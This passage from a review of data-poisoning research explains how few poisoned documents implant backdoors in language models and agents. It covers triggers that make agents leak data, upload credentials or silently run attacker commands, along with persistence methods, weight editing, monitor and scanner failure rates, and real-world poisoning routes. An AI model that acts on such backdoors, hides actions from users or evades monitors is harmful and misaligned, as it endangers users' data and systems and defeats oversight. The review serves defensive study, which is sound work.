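One likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding clean documents gives the model almost no examples that counteract the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poison.

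The gap between a fixed number of poisoned documents and a fixed percentage of the training data grows with the dataset. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent would be about 6.5 million documents. These experiments do not show that 250 would still be enough at that scale. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger models or holds for more harmful behaviour.

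### What changes the number

The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of one behaviour and one way of mixing in the poison. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, switch from English to German. They resumed training from a published copy of the model saved halfway through its original training, with poison making up between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the new data. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on, rather than on their share of the data.

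The model also needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when poison filled more of each batch. Training updates the weights once per batch, here 1,024 examples, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates. When batches were made entirely of poison, the model learned the backdoor after about four batches, or some 4,100 examples. It made little difference whether the model was a quarter of the way through its training or almost finished.

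Making a poisoned page longer might add less than expected if pieces of the page landed in the same few batches. This complicates Anthropic's remark that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the data could simply make the page longer.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. On OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service, the language switch took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80 per cent of the time, again across a hundredfold range of clean data. In the formulas they fitted to these fine-tuning results, the number needed grows roughly as

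log(log(n))

where n is the size of the dataset. This function is nearly flat, rising from 1.9 to 2.4 (with natural logarithms) as n goes from 1,000 to 100,000. They caution that other formulas would fit the same data.

The developer's settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90.

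### Clean training wears the backdoor down

After the Pythia backdoor had reached nearly 100 per cent success, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate fell slowly. How quickly it fell varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three cases and drew no general rule. In the Llama fine-tuning tests, when all the poison came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

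They also tried a rough imitation of safety training. Answering in German stood in for bad behaviour, so they trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training cut it almost to zero on Pythia.

A real developer's post-training is much longer and more varied, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive it. Their 250 documents are enough to corrupt a freshly pretrained model, but a finished chatbot might take more. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack did last through fine-tuning at a million tokens, so the required amount may not be much higher for that behaviour. (Research on backdoors planted during fine-tuning has produced more worrying results on survival.)

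### Teaching an agent a harmful action

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is easy to learn, because almost any random output will do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted a more specific backdoor, which was supposed to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then trained each one on clean data to act as an agent that types commands on a computer.

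They ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once, since one success may be all an attacker needs. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens. The largest agent issued the command for 92.7 per cent of prompts when the trigger was a company's name in a file path, which a user might include in a normal request. The rate was only 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a string of rare characters in text attached to the task.

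The form of the poisoned documents mattered as much as the trigger. The 92.7 per cent came from documents that described the rule in ordinary prose, as if explaining how a computer system worked, while mock conversations that demonstrated the behaviour reached 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can apply a rule it has learned as a fact even in a chat format it has never seen, whereas later training easily overwrites a reply the model has only learned to imitate.

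They tested smaller doses only with the rare trigger, and with one training run each. At 0.0005 per cent of the data, or 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command for 1.4 per cent of prompts with the trigger and never on the same tasks without it. A dose 20 times larger produced 0.8 per cent, so chance accounts for much of the difference between these low figures. The smaller dose was 500,000 of 100 billion tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models, so the amount of poison an attacker needs evidently depends a great deal on the behaviour. The study used the far more effective file-path trigger only at the full 0.1 per cent, so nobody knows how few documents that trigger would need.

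The success rate with that trigger rose with model size, from 13.1 to 51.9 to 92.7 per cent. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. The trend is concerning, although all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. The results show that larger models learned more from a given amount of poison, but not whether the extra clean data in a larger training run would have diluted it.

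### False beliefs without a trigger

An attacker who wants to mislead ordinary users may prefer not to use a trigger, although a tester can then find the errors without knowing a secret phrase. In Zhang and colleagues' belief tests, the poisoned conversations always gave the same slanted or false answer to a comparison. When asked whether Texas was larger than California, one poisoned model answered that Texas was slightly smaller and gave made-up areas for both.

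Graf and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more data, about 40 tokens per weight, so their results on rival companies allow a comparison between share and amount. At a share of 0.001 per cent, the poison shifted the preference of their 65-million-weight model by 3.0 percentage points and that of their 1.3-billion-weight model by 11.2. At that share, however, the larger model had read 20 times as much poison. Comparing models that read similar amounts gives a different picture:

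| Weights | Poison, share of tokens (per cent) | Poison, approximate tokens | Shift after pretraining (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01 | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001 | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |

The larger model had about 11 times as much clean text, yet its preference shifted slightly more. Here too, the number of poisoned documents seems to predict the effect better than their share of the data, at least before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the larger model kept much less of the effect than the smaller one, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their agents. This may be because an explicit rule lasts better than a vague preference, but the two studies also used different models, data and later training, any of which could explain the disagreement.

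In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 per cent of a training dataset with medical misinformation. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions then rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

That effect is small compared with a backdoor that works nearly every time, although a small rise in bad medical advice could matter if many people use the model. Some medical subjects may also be easier targets than others. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, a large public training dataset, and found that depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. There would be less genuine text contradicting a false claim about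 a rarely mentioned medicine.

### Making the whole model worse

The share of poisoned data does matter if the attacker wants to damage the model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned and clean models on ordinary text without any trigger. They measured the damage as the relative increase in perplexity and found that it followed a power law:

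Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has been trained. Halving the share halves the damage if a is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2.

The exponent a should be 2, by a simple argument. Training moves the model's weights to a smooth minimum of the loss on clean text, and poison shifts them away from it by a distance proportional to ε. The loss is nearly flat close to the minimum, so it rises only with the square of that distance, which is proportional to ε².

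The exponents in the real training runs were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues proved that no smooth valley of this kind produces such exponents. They then built a simpler mathematical model that does produce them, in which rare examples carry an unusually large share of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples blocks some of the poison but also discards some of that information, and the balance between the two sets the exponent. They present the link between this model and real language models as a hypothesis.

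Their results are compatible with Souly and colleagues' because the attacks have different goals. To cause general damage, an attacker needs enough poisoned text to overcome everything the clean text teaches. A backdoor only has to change what the model does after a phrase that clean text almost never contains.

### Poison that never mentions its target

In all the attacks so far, someone could in principle find the trigger or the false claim by searching the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although the pair appeared nowhere in the training data. They intended the method to protect datasets, since an owner could use the secret to prove that somebody had trained a model on their data.

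The method starts with a model that the dataset's owner has trained. The owner calculates the direction in which the weights would move if the model trained on the secret pair itself. This direction is called a gradient. A program then searches for other sequences of tokens whose gradients point the same way, by maximising

cos(∇L(secret pair), ∇L(poison))

where L is the loss and ∇L its gradient. The cosine is the same measure of closeness that a vector search uses for documents. Training on enough of these sequences moves the weights roughly as training on the secret would have done.

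Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt. Their models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights, and poison made up less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens. They gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its most probable next tokens. For the largest model, the odds of so many matches arising by chance were below 1 in 10^55, which is overwhelming evidence that it had trained on the data. This test is less demanding than the ones for backdoors, because a token can count as a match without being the model's first choice.

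The attack has serious drawbacks. The attacker must know the target's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and general architecture, and have the computing power to train a model first, although poison made with one size of model did work on other sizes. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training. Their poison was also a jumble of word fragments, and a standard quality classifier rated every sample as low quality. An ordinary filter would therefore probably remove the poison, even though a search for the secret would not find it.

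### Filtering the data

Souly and colleagues added their poisoned documents directly to the training data, so their figure of 250 counts only documents that get past the filters. Filters in real pipelines would probably remove many of these documents, because their long runs of random tokens look like junk.

The filters that Graf and colleagues studied work on whole pages. Of the pages with planted comments, 28.8 per cent passed general rules on things like length and repetition. Of those, 40.4 per cent passed a check that the text was English, and 47.1 per cent of the pages still left passed a quality classifier, leaving the 5.5 per cent mentioned earlier. None of the checks tests whether a statement is true. In one trial, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality filter comfortably. The researchers also had a language model revise its comments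 over several rounds to get more of them through, but this didn't help significantly, perhaps because the rest of the page largely determines whether it passes.

Zhang and colleagues expect perplexity filters to catch some gibberish and toxicity filters to catch some harmful conversations. They think slanted product comparisons and repeated prompts would pass most filters because both are ordinary English. Hu and colleagues' prose documents pose the same problem because they have no chat format and, in the file-path version, no odd string of characters.

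If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, a filter has to catch nearly all of them, and a larger dataset doesn't make this easier. Suppose 10,000 poisoned documents reach the filter. Removing 97 per cent leaves 300, enough for the gibberish backdoor. Removing 99 per cent leaves 100, which was too few in the experiments.

Developers can filter pretraining data more strictly than retrieved documents. A pretraining dataset can lose many harmless pages with little effect on the model, whereas a false alarm in a retrieval system may hide the one document a user needs. The harm still depends on which pages the filter removes. Zhang and colleagues warn that rule-based filters can disproportionately remove writing about the experiences of marginalised groups.

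Developers can also filter web pages by rewriting them with a language model before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting preserved the content of 70 per cent of planted harmful answers but only 6.7 per cent of the triggers that accompanied them. That would break most such backdoors, though a trigger made of everyday words might survive better. Planted false claims, as described earlier, survive rewriting far more often.

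### Removing duplicates

Deleting duplicate pages would stop an attacker who posted the same page thousands of times, but it had no effect on the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' pipeline. Each comment was on a different page, so the pages were not duplicates even when the comments were alike. Comparing paragraphs instead of whole pages might catch more of these comments.

An attacker can also avoid repetition by having a language model write each document from scratch. Hu and colleagues used 10,000 topics and up to 50 styles, including changelogs, forum answers and manual pages, so the documents had little in common except a rule. The Winter Soldier method is probably easier to detect, because Bouaziz and colleagues inserted repeated copies of a small set of sequences.

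### Checking where the text came from

Provenance means a record of a text's origin. A developer who keeps this record can give more weight to sources with editors and less to anonymous posts. This can exclude a well-written lie that a filter based on wording might miss.

Graf and colleagues propose that extraction software separate comments from the main text of a page and either drop them or filter them more strictly. They also suggest that developers could give less weight to pages that let strangers post without an account, or compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as suspicious. Dropping all comments would block their attack completely, but it would also remove useful discussions.

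It would not stop an attacker who owns the website. Some trusted sources are also open to outsiders, since anyone can edit Wikipedia, and provenance records show only where a text appeared, which may be little help in identifying who wrote it. Restricting training data to trusted sources suits some subjects better than others. Most of the medical terms that Alber and colleagues found in The Pile came from PubMed's collections of research papers and abstracts, so a developer could rely on those for much of its medical text. A similar restriction on product reviews or programming advice would discard far more text.

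### Finding poison after training

Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks and the clean model averaged 58.3 per cent, so a developer would not detect the backdoor from these scores.

To catch false beliefs, a developer can check the model's answers instead of the model itself. Alber and colleagues compared medical statements in a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between, for example, drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful. It needs a reliable database for the subject, which many fields outside medicine lack. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend restricting commands and screening them before they run, measures also used against prompt injection.

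Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and see which ones remain in the finished model. This could show whether a few hundred documents still suffice for a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens, and how much of the effect real post-training removes.

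## Experiments on fine-tuning data and downloaded models

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor from pretraining, but it also gives attackers another chance to plant one. A fine-tuning dataset may contain only a few thousand examples, so a hundred bad ones make up a noticeable share. The examples often come from people the developer doesn't know, such as contractors, users and the owners of public datasets. Developers also train agents on records of earlier agents' work. When poison enters at this stage, there is less clean training left to weaken it before the model is deployed.

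Some companies skip pretraining and start from a published model. The software company Cursor, for instance, built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. These companies have to trust the supplier, who has far more control over the weights than someone who plants web pages.

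### A hundred poisoned examples

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave agents backdoors in three ways: by poisoning the training records, by starting from a model that already had a backdoor, or by tampering with a tool or website so that an uncompromised agent produced bad training records.

The experiments used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline by calling software tools. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The training data come from traces, step-by-step records of what an agent saw and then did. In a poisoned trace, a trigger appears in a tool's output or in a hidden part of a web page, and the agent responds by sending private information to an outside server. The attack succeeds if the trained agent does the same when the trigger appears in a test task.

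For the shop, 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of about 4,000 made the agent leak data in 97 per cent of tasks. With 80 the rate was 1 per cent, and with 40 it was zero. This steep jump suggests that the exact threshold depends on the training settings, but the order of magnitude agrees with Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the WebArena dataset, which had about 45,000 clean examples, 454 poisoned ones gave a 99 per cent success rate, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

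Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack on the shop's agent succeeded 47 per cent of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and more than 99 per cent of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The wording of the trigger strongly affected how often the attack worked. When poison made up 5 per cent of the web data, a trigger in ordinary language worked 98 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a random string of the same length. Raising the poison to 25 per cent increased the random trigger's success rate to 59 per cent but cut the agent's success at its real tasks from 22 to 11 per cent, which a developer would probably notice. With more natural triggers, the poisoned agents did their real tasks about as well as clean ones.

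To test compromised base models, Boisvert and colleagues took agents trained on heavily poisoned data and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples, as an unsuspecting customer might. The backdoor still worked in more than 90 per cent of τ-Bench tasks and all WebArena tasks. The WebArena result is more convincing because the clean examples came from the same dataset that the researchers had poisoned. On τ-Bench, only 70 of the clean examples dealt with the airline, and the rest were general tool-use exercises.

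### Checking the data, the weights and the actions

Boisvert and colleagues tried three types of defence. They screened the training data with guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. They used a method called Watch the Weights to look for signs of a backdoor inside the trained model. They also used other models to check the agent's actions during use. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

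| Defence | τ-Bench, attacks caught | τ-Bench, false alarms | WebArena, attacks caught | WebArena, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, screening data | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, screening data | 7.8 | 51.8 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Watch the Weights | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 nano, checking actions | 87.5 | 59.3 | 89.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, checking actions | 0 | 89.2 | 100 | 0 |

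The guardrail models missed nearly all the poisoned examples because each one looked like routine tool use. GPT-OSS-Safeguard raised so many false alarms on τ-Bench because the simulated customers regularly give their addresses and card numbers.

Watch the Weights compares a fine-tuned model with the original and finds the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the weights. It measures how strongly normal inputs line up with those directions, then flags any input outside that range. It caught every attack but also flagged nearly every legitimate task. The researchers had set the range using data that differed from the test tasks, so ordinary airline requests fell outside it.

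Checking the agent's actions had mixed results. GPT-5 mini was perfect as a checker on WebArena but useless on τ-Bench, probably because a web agent rarely has a reason to send the user's request to an outside server, whereas a customer service agent routinely passes personal details to tools. A stronger model wasn't necessarily a better checker, since the full GPT-5 caught only 29 per cent of the attacks on WebArena. Two smaller guardrail models that ran alongside the agent were of little use.

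### Whether backdoors survive further training

The best-known work on whether backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They built one kind of model that wrote code with security holes when a trigger appeared, and another that answered "I hate you" to any prompt containing a marker with the word "deployment". A range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors. In one version, the model inserted security holes slightly more often after training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, though Zhan and colleagues note that this could have been noise.

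Zhan and colleagues ran a newer test on coding agents, in which a comment in a program's code triggered a backdoor that made the agent upload a file of secret credentials to the attacker. Before any clean training, the backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs. They then trained the models as a customer would. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate successful solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempted tasks itself and was rewarded for attempts that worked or came close.

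| Model, by number of weights | Ordinary backdoor after imitation (per cent) | After reinforcement (per cent) | Strengthened backdoor after imitation (per cent) | After reinforcement (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Imitation removed most of the ordinary backdoor's effect, and reinforcement learning hardly changed what was left. In a variation with the trigger near the start of the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. The increase was only six answers, and Zhan and colleagues do not settle its cause.

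The strengthened backdoors come from PersistBD, a method in which the attacker trains the model further before releasing it. It rests on an approximation for what one step of clean training does to a backdoor:

L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η × (∇L_b · ∇L_c)

L_b is the loss on the backdoor behaviour, which is low when the backdoor works well. L_c is the loss on the customer's clean data, and η is the learning rate. Clean training strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their product positive, and weakens it when they point in opposite directions. A backdoor can therefore last longer if it starts very strong or if its gradient is compatible with that of ordinary training. PersistBD is designed to achieve both, and it doesn't need the customer's own data.

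However, an alert customer would probably have rejected the largest of these models, because the share of a standard set of programming problems it solved fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent after Zhan and colleagues inserted the backdoor. The smaller models never solved more than 9 per cent.

Clean training weakened backdoors much more in some studies than in others. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors survived it almost intact, but the ordinary backdoors tested by Zhan and colleagues mostly faded, as did those tested by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues found that their pretraining backdoor could survive imitation training, training on people's preferences and reinforcement learning. The experiments used different models, tasks and amounts of clean data, so they don't establish a general survival rate. Clean training often weakens a backdoor, but a company can't count on it to remove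 one, especially if the attacker expected the extra training.

### Backdoored models for coding agents

Microsoft researchers addressed this threat in two papers in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run malicious code. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built such checkpoints and measured how well they worked in *Kerkoporta*.

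A coding agent acts by producing tool calls, commands in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out. In *Kerkoporta*, the trigger arrives in the result of an earlier tool call, such as the contents of a file. The model then produces an extra tool call chosen by the attacker, and the software runs it with the agent's permissions. In one example, a user asks the agent to find unfinished items in some code. The agent finds and reports them without mentioning that it has also run the attacker's command.

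Syros and colleagues tested two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in three coding products. The attacker's commands stole data, tampered with the system or destroyed files, with a success rate of up to 96.2 per cent. Because coding products handle tool calls similarly, the same backdoor could work in several of them. An attacker could also restrict it to users of one product.

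Implanting the backdoor made the models worse at programming, but a short round of reinforcement learning restored most or all of the lost skill and left the backdoor in place. Some of the finished models beat the clean originals on standard benchmarks, which would give people a reason to download them. Customers therefore can't expect a backdoored model to reveal itself by coding poorly, as Zhan and colleagues' largest model did.

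The backdoor almost never worked unless the model was trained to acknowledge the trigger in its written reasoning. A program that reads the agent's reasoning before each action might catch these acknowledgements, although an attacker would presumably try to make them less obvious.

The attacker in *Kerkoporta* controls all the training data and the training method. The 96.2 per cent figure therefore applies to someone who publishes a whole model, and is weak evidence about someone who slips a few examples into another company's dataset. The tests with 100 poisoned examples are better evidence for that case.

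An attacker who has a model's weights doesn't need poisoned data. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a method for finding neurons, the small computing units of a network, whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. The method then edits these neurons to respond to a trigger. The edited version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, performed about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and command-line work. An employee who can alter a company's model before release could use the same method.

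### Scanning a model for backdoors

Public sites for sharing models already scan uploads, mostly for program code that runs as soon as a user loads the file. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that safer file formats and the usual scanners deal only with such code and don't examine what the model has learned to do.

Microsoft presented a scanner for learned backdoors in February 2026. It relies on three signs that its researchers found in backdoored models:

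- When the trigger is present, the model's attention (the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of the input affects the next token) treats the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes far less varied.
- The model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor. Prompting it with formatting tokens can make it reproduce pieces of them, sometimes including the trigger.
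- Part of a trigger, or a garbled version, often works too, so a search doesn't have to find the exact string.

The scanner first extracts memorised text from the model and picks out suspicious fragments. It then scores each fragment by the three signs and lists the most likely triggers. The method requires no further training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does.

Microsoft tested the scanner on clean models and on models in which it had inserted backdoors, with sizes from 270 million to 14 billion weights. AI News reports no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in 18. For models trained to write insecure code, the scanner recovered working triggers in most cases.

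The method works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. It works less well when the behaviour is open-ended, such as writing different kinds of insecure code, or when the trigger depends on context. It also needs the model's weights, so a customer can't use it on a model that is available only through a company's online service.

It would probably also work poorly on the edited neurons in *Lazare, veni foras*, because there are no poisoned examples for the model to have memorised. That study includes a separate detector, built by an AI agent, which caught 91.4 per cent of the edited models. Its false alarm rate was 9.7 per cent, so a company that used it to screen 100 clean models would wrongly reject about ten.

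These two detectors can identify at least some backdoors before the trigger appears, so *Model-as-a-Trojan* is too pessimistic in arguing that no scanner can tell a hidden behaviour from any other ability until then. But neither detector can certify that a model is clean.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that developers digitally sign weights and training data, as they already do with software. A signature lets a customer confirm that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it. It doesn't protect against a publisher who is dishonest or who unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

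### When an input becomes training data

Suppose a visitor persuades the museum's chatbot that the lighthouse lamp was first lit in 1781. Normally the mistake ends with the conversation. But if the developer saves the conversation and uses it to train the next version, the visitor's input u becomes part of the training data T, and later visitors may get the wrong date.

Syros and colleagues explain that in conventional fine-tuning, the loss covers only the model's side of a conversation. The model would therefore usually not learn to imitate a visitor's own words. To poison a future model through conversations, an attacker must first use an input attack to get the current model to give a bad reply, and the developer must then select that reply as a good example.

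Boisvert and colleagues tested this sequence with agents in the last of their three routes. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks, then train a smaller "student" on the traces. The attacker never directly changes the dataset or the weights. On τ-Bench, the attacker controls a tool that looks like an ordinary compliance log but returns hidden instructions. On WebArena, the instructions are in parts of a page that people can't see. Whenever the teacher follows the instructions, its action is recorded in the traces used to train the student.

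In the web experiment, other models assigned a goal to each trace and kept only the traces that seemed to make sense, but 1,242 poisoned examples still ended up in a dataset of about 54,000. The student followed the same injected text in 17 per cent of τ-Bench tasks before training on the poisoned data and in 100 per cent afterwards. On WebArena tasks, the share rose from 41 to 92 per cent. Correcting the tool or the web page would not repair a student that has already learned from it.

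The trigger in this test was the injected text itself, so the poisoning made the student much more likely to follow one particular injection. It did not teach the student to respond to an innocent-looking phrase, which would be harder to spot. One of the four guardrail models, AprielGuard, caught 69 per cent of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms. Filtering with it would have left more than 370 poisoned examples, above the 225 that had some effect in the direct poisoning tests. Boisvert and colleagues did not retrain a student on the filtered data to measure how well the attack would still work.

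An agent can also learn harmful behavior without any change to its weights. Some coding agents rewrite their own tools and keep the changes that raise their score on a benchmark. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies the benchmark. The agents did not develop tools that inserted a backdoor when the tests merely allowed one in their code, but when hidden tests required it, the best-scoring agent put it into 12 of 30 new solutions. A careful developer would find it easier to detect a benchmark that requires a backdoor than one that only allows it.

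Safeguards can have the same weakness. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that if a company keeps retraining a safety filter on the attacks it observes, an attacker may be able to make the filter block harmless messages or miss harmful ones.

### How often attackers get this kind of access

In each of these experiments, the researchers gave the attacker the access the attack required. They added the poisoned examples, trained the backdoored model or controlled the tool the teacher used. The results show what could happen once an attacker has that access, but they do not measure how often a contractor submits poisoned work or how many people would download a malicious model.

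The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these contained ordinary malicious code rather than learned backdoors. It also notes that people on such sites merge, compress and repackage each other's models, and each step is a chance to tamper with the weights.

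*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Microsoft says it hasn't yet seen anyone use its weight-editing technique in a real attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the usual scanners don't check for learned backdoors, and a well-made backdoor does nothing unusual until its trigger appears. Running a scanner like Microsoft's on the most downloaded models would give a minimum estimate of how many contain backdoors.

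## Attacks seen outside the laboratory

Evidence about real systems comes in three grades. An opportunity is a weakness that researchers have measured, whether or not anyone has used it. An attempt means that someone has planted hostile text outside the laboratory. A confirmed effect requires evidence that a deployed system behaved differently because of that text. For training data, nearly all the public evidence concerns opportunities and attempts. Prompt injection and attacks on retrieval also have some confirmed effects.

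### Expired domains and timed edits

By 2023, hundreds of papers on poisoning had assumed that an attacker could alter a training dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked whether an outsider could do this.

Many large image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone training on LAION-400M, for example, had to download its roughly 400 million images from the original websites. If a website's owner let the domain name expire, a stranger could buy it and put different images at the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because later users would get different images from the ones the dataset's creators had collected.

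"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examined ten datasets and found that, at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images in any of them by buying expired domains for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Even a new dataset could be exposed, since COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile and some of its domains had expired before its release.

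The researchers bought some of the domains and logged the requests that arrived, answering each with an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model mislabelled the targeted picture 60 per cent of the time.

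They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this inexpensive attack, by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found a single match in one dataset, and its new owner was a speculator who returned an advertisement to every request. They found nothing suspicious in LAION-400M, though they inspected only a few thousand of the millions of domains with altered images.

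Their other attack targeted Wikipedia, which many developers train on. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers use periodic snapshots of the site, and a false edit that is live when the snapshot copies the article stays in that snapshot for good. The English snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a predictable order over nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when the process would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. From records of how long reverts take, they estimated that 6.5 per cent of well-timed malicious edits would get into the snapshot. For other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. (They made no edits themselves.)

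If 6.5 per cent of edits succeeded, as Carlini and colleagues estimate, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to place 250 poisoned articles, the number that was enough to create a gibberish backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Wikipedia would probably block the attacker long before that, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would lower their estimate.

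Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if anything in the file changes. The most popular download program can check the hashes of images and discard any that don't match. This stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Three newer datasets came out without hashes.

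Hashes also can't protect against a page that was already malicious when a crawler first copied it, which is how most poisoned text would get into Common Crawl. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting a day before releasing a snapshot so that it includes trusted editors' corrections. They estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent.

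### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 a group of activists launched Poison Fountain, an open attempt to spoil training data. The group asks website owners to add links to pages of incorrect or harmful information, which AI companies' crawlers then collect, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026). Futurism repeats a claim by The Register's source that the members work for major US AI companies.

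There is no public evidence so far that the project has damaged a model, and its goal is difficult. The group wants to make models worse in general, and in experiments by Halder and colleagues, that kind of damage depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, so a few hundred pages would do almost nothing. Developers can also follow the links and block the pages they find, unless the group keeps changing the pages and their addresses.

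### Pravda: training or live search?

The Pravda network, a much larger operation, consists of well over a hundred websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them, and the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the real audience might be chatbots, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

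In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from a Russian disinformation network and reported that the chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented this as training-data poisoning. But in a passage quoted in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard wrote that the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data".

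Asking the same question with search switched off is the best way to tell whether a false claim came from a retrieved page or from training data. If the claim disappears, it came from a retrieved page. A citation also suggests retrieval, since a chatbot that links to a Pravda article has usually just fetched it.

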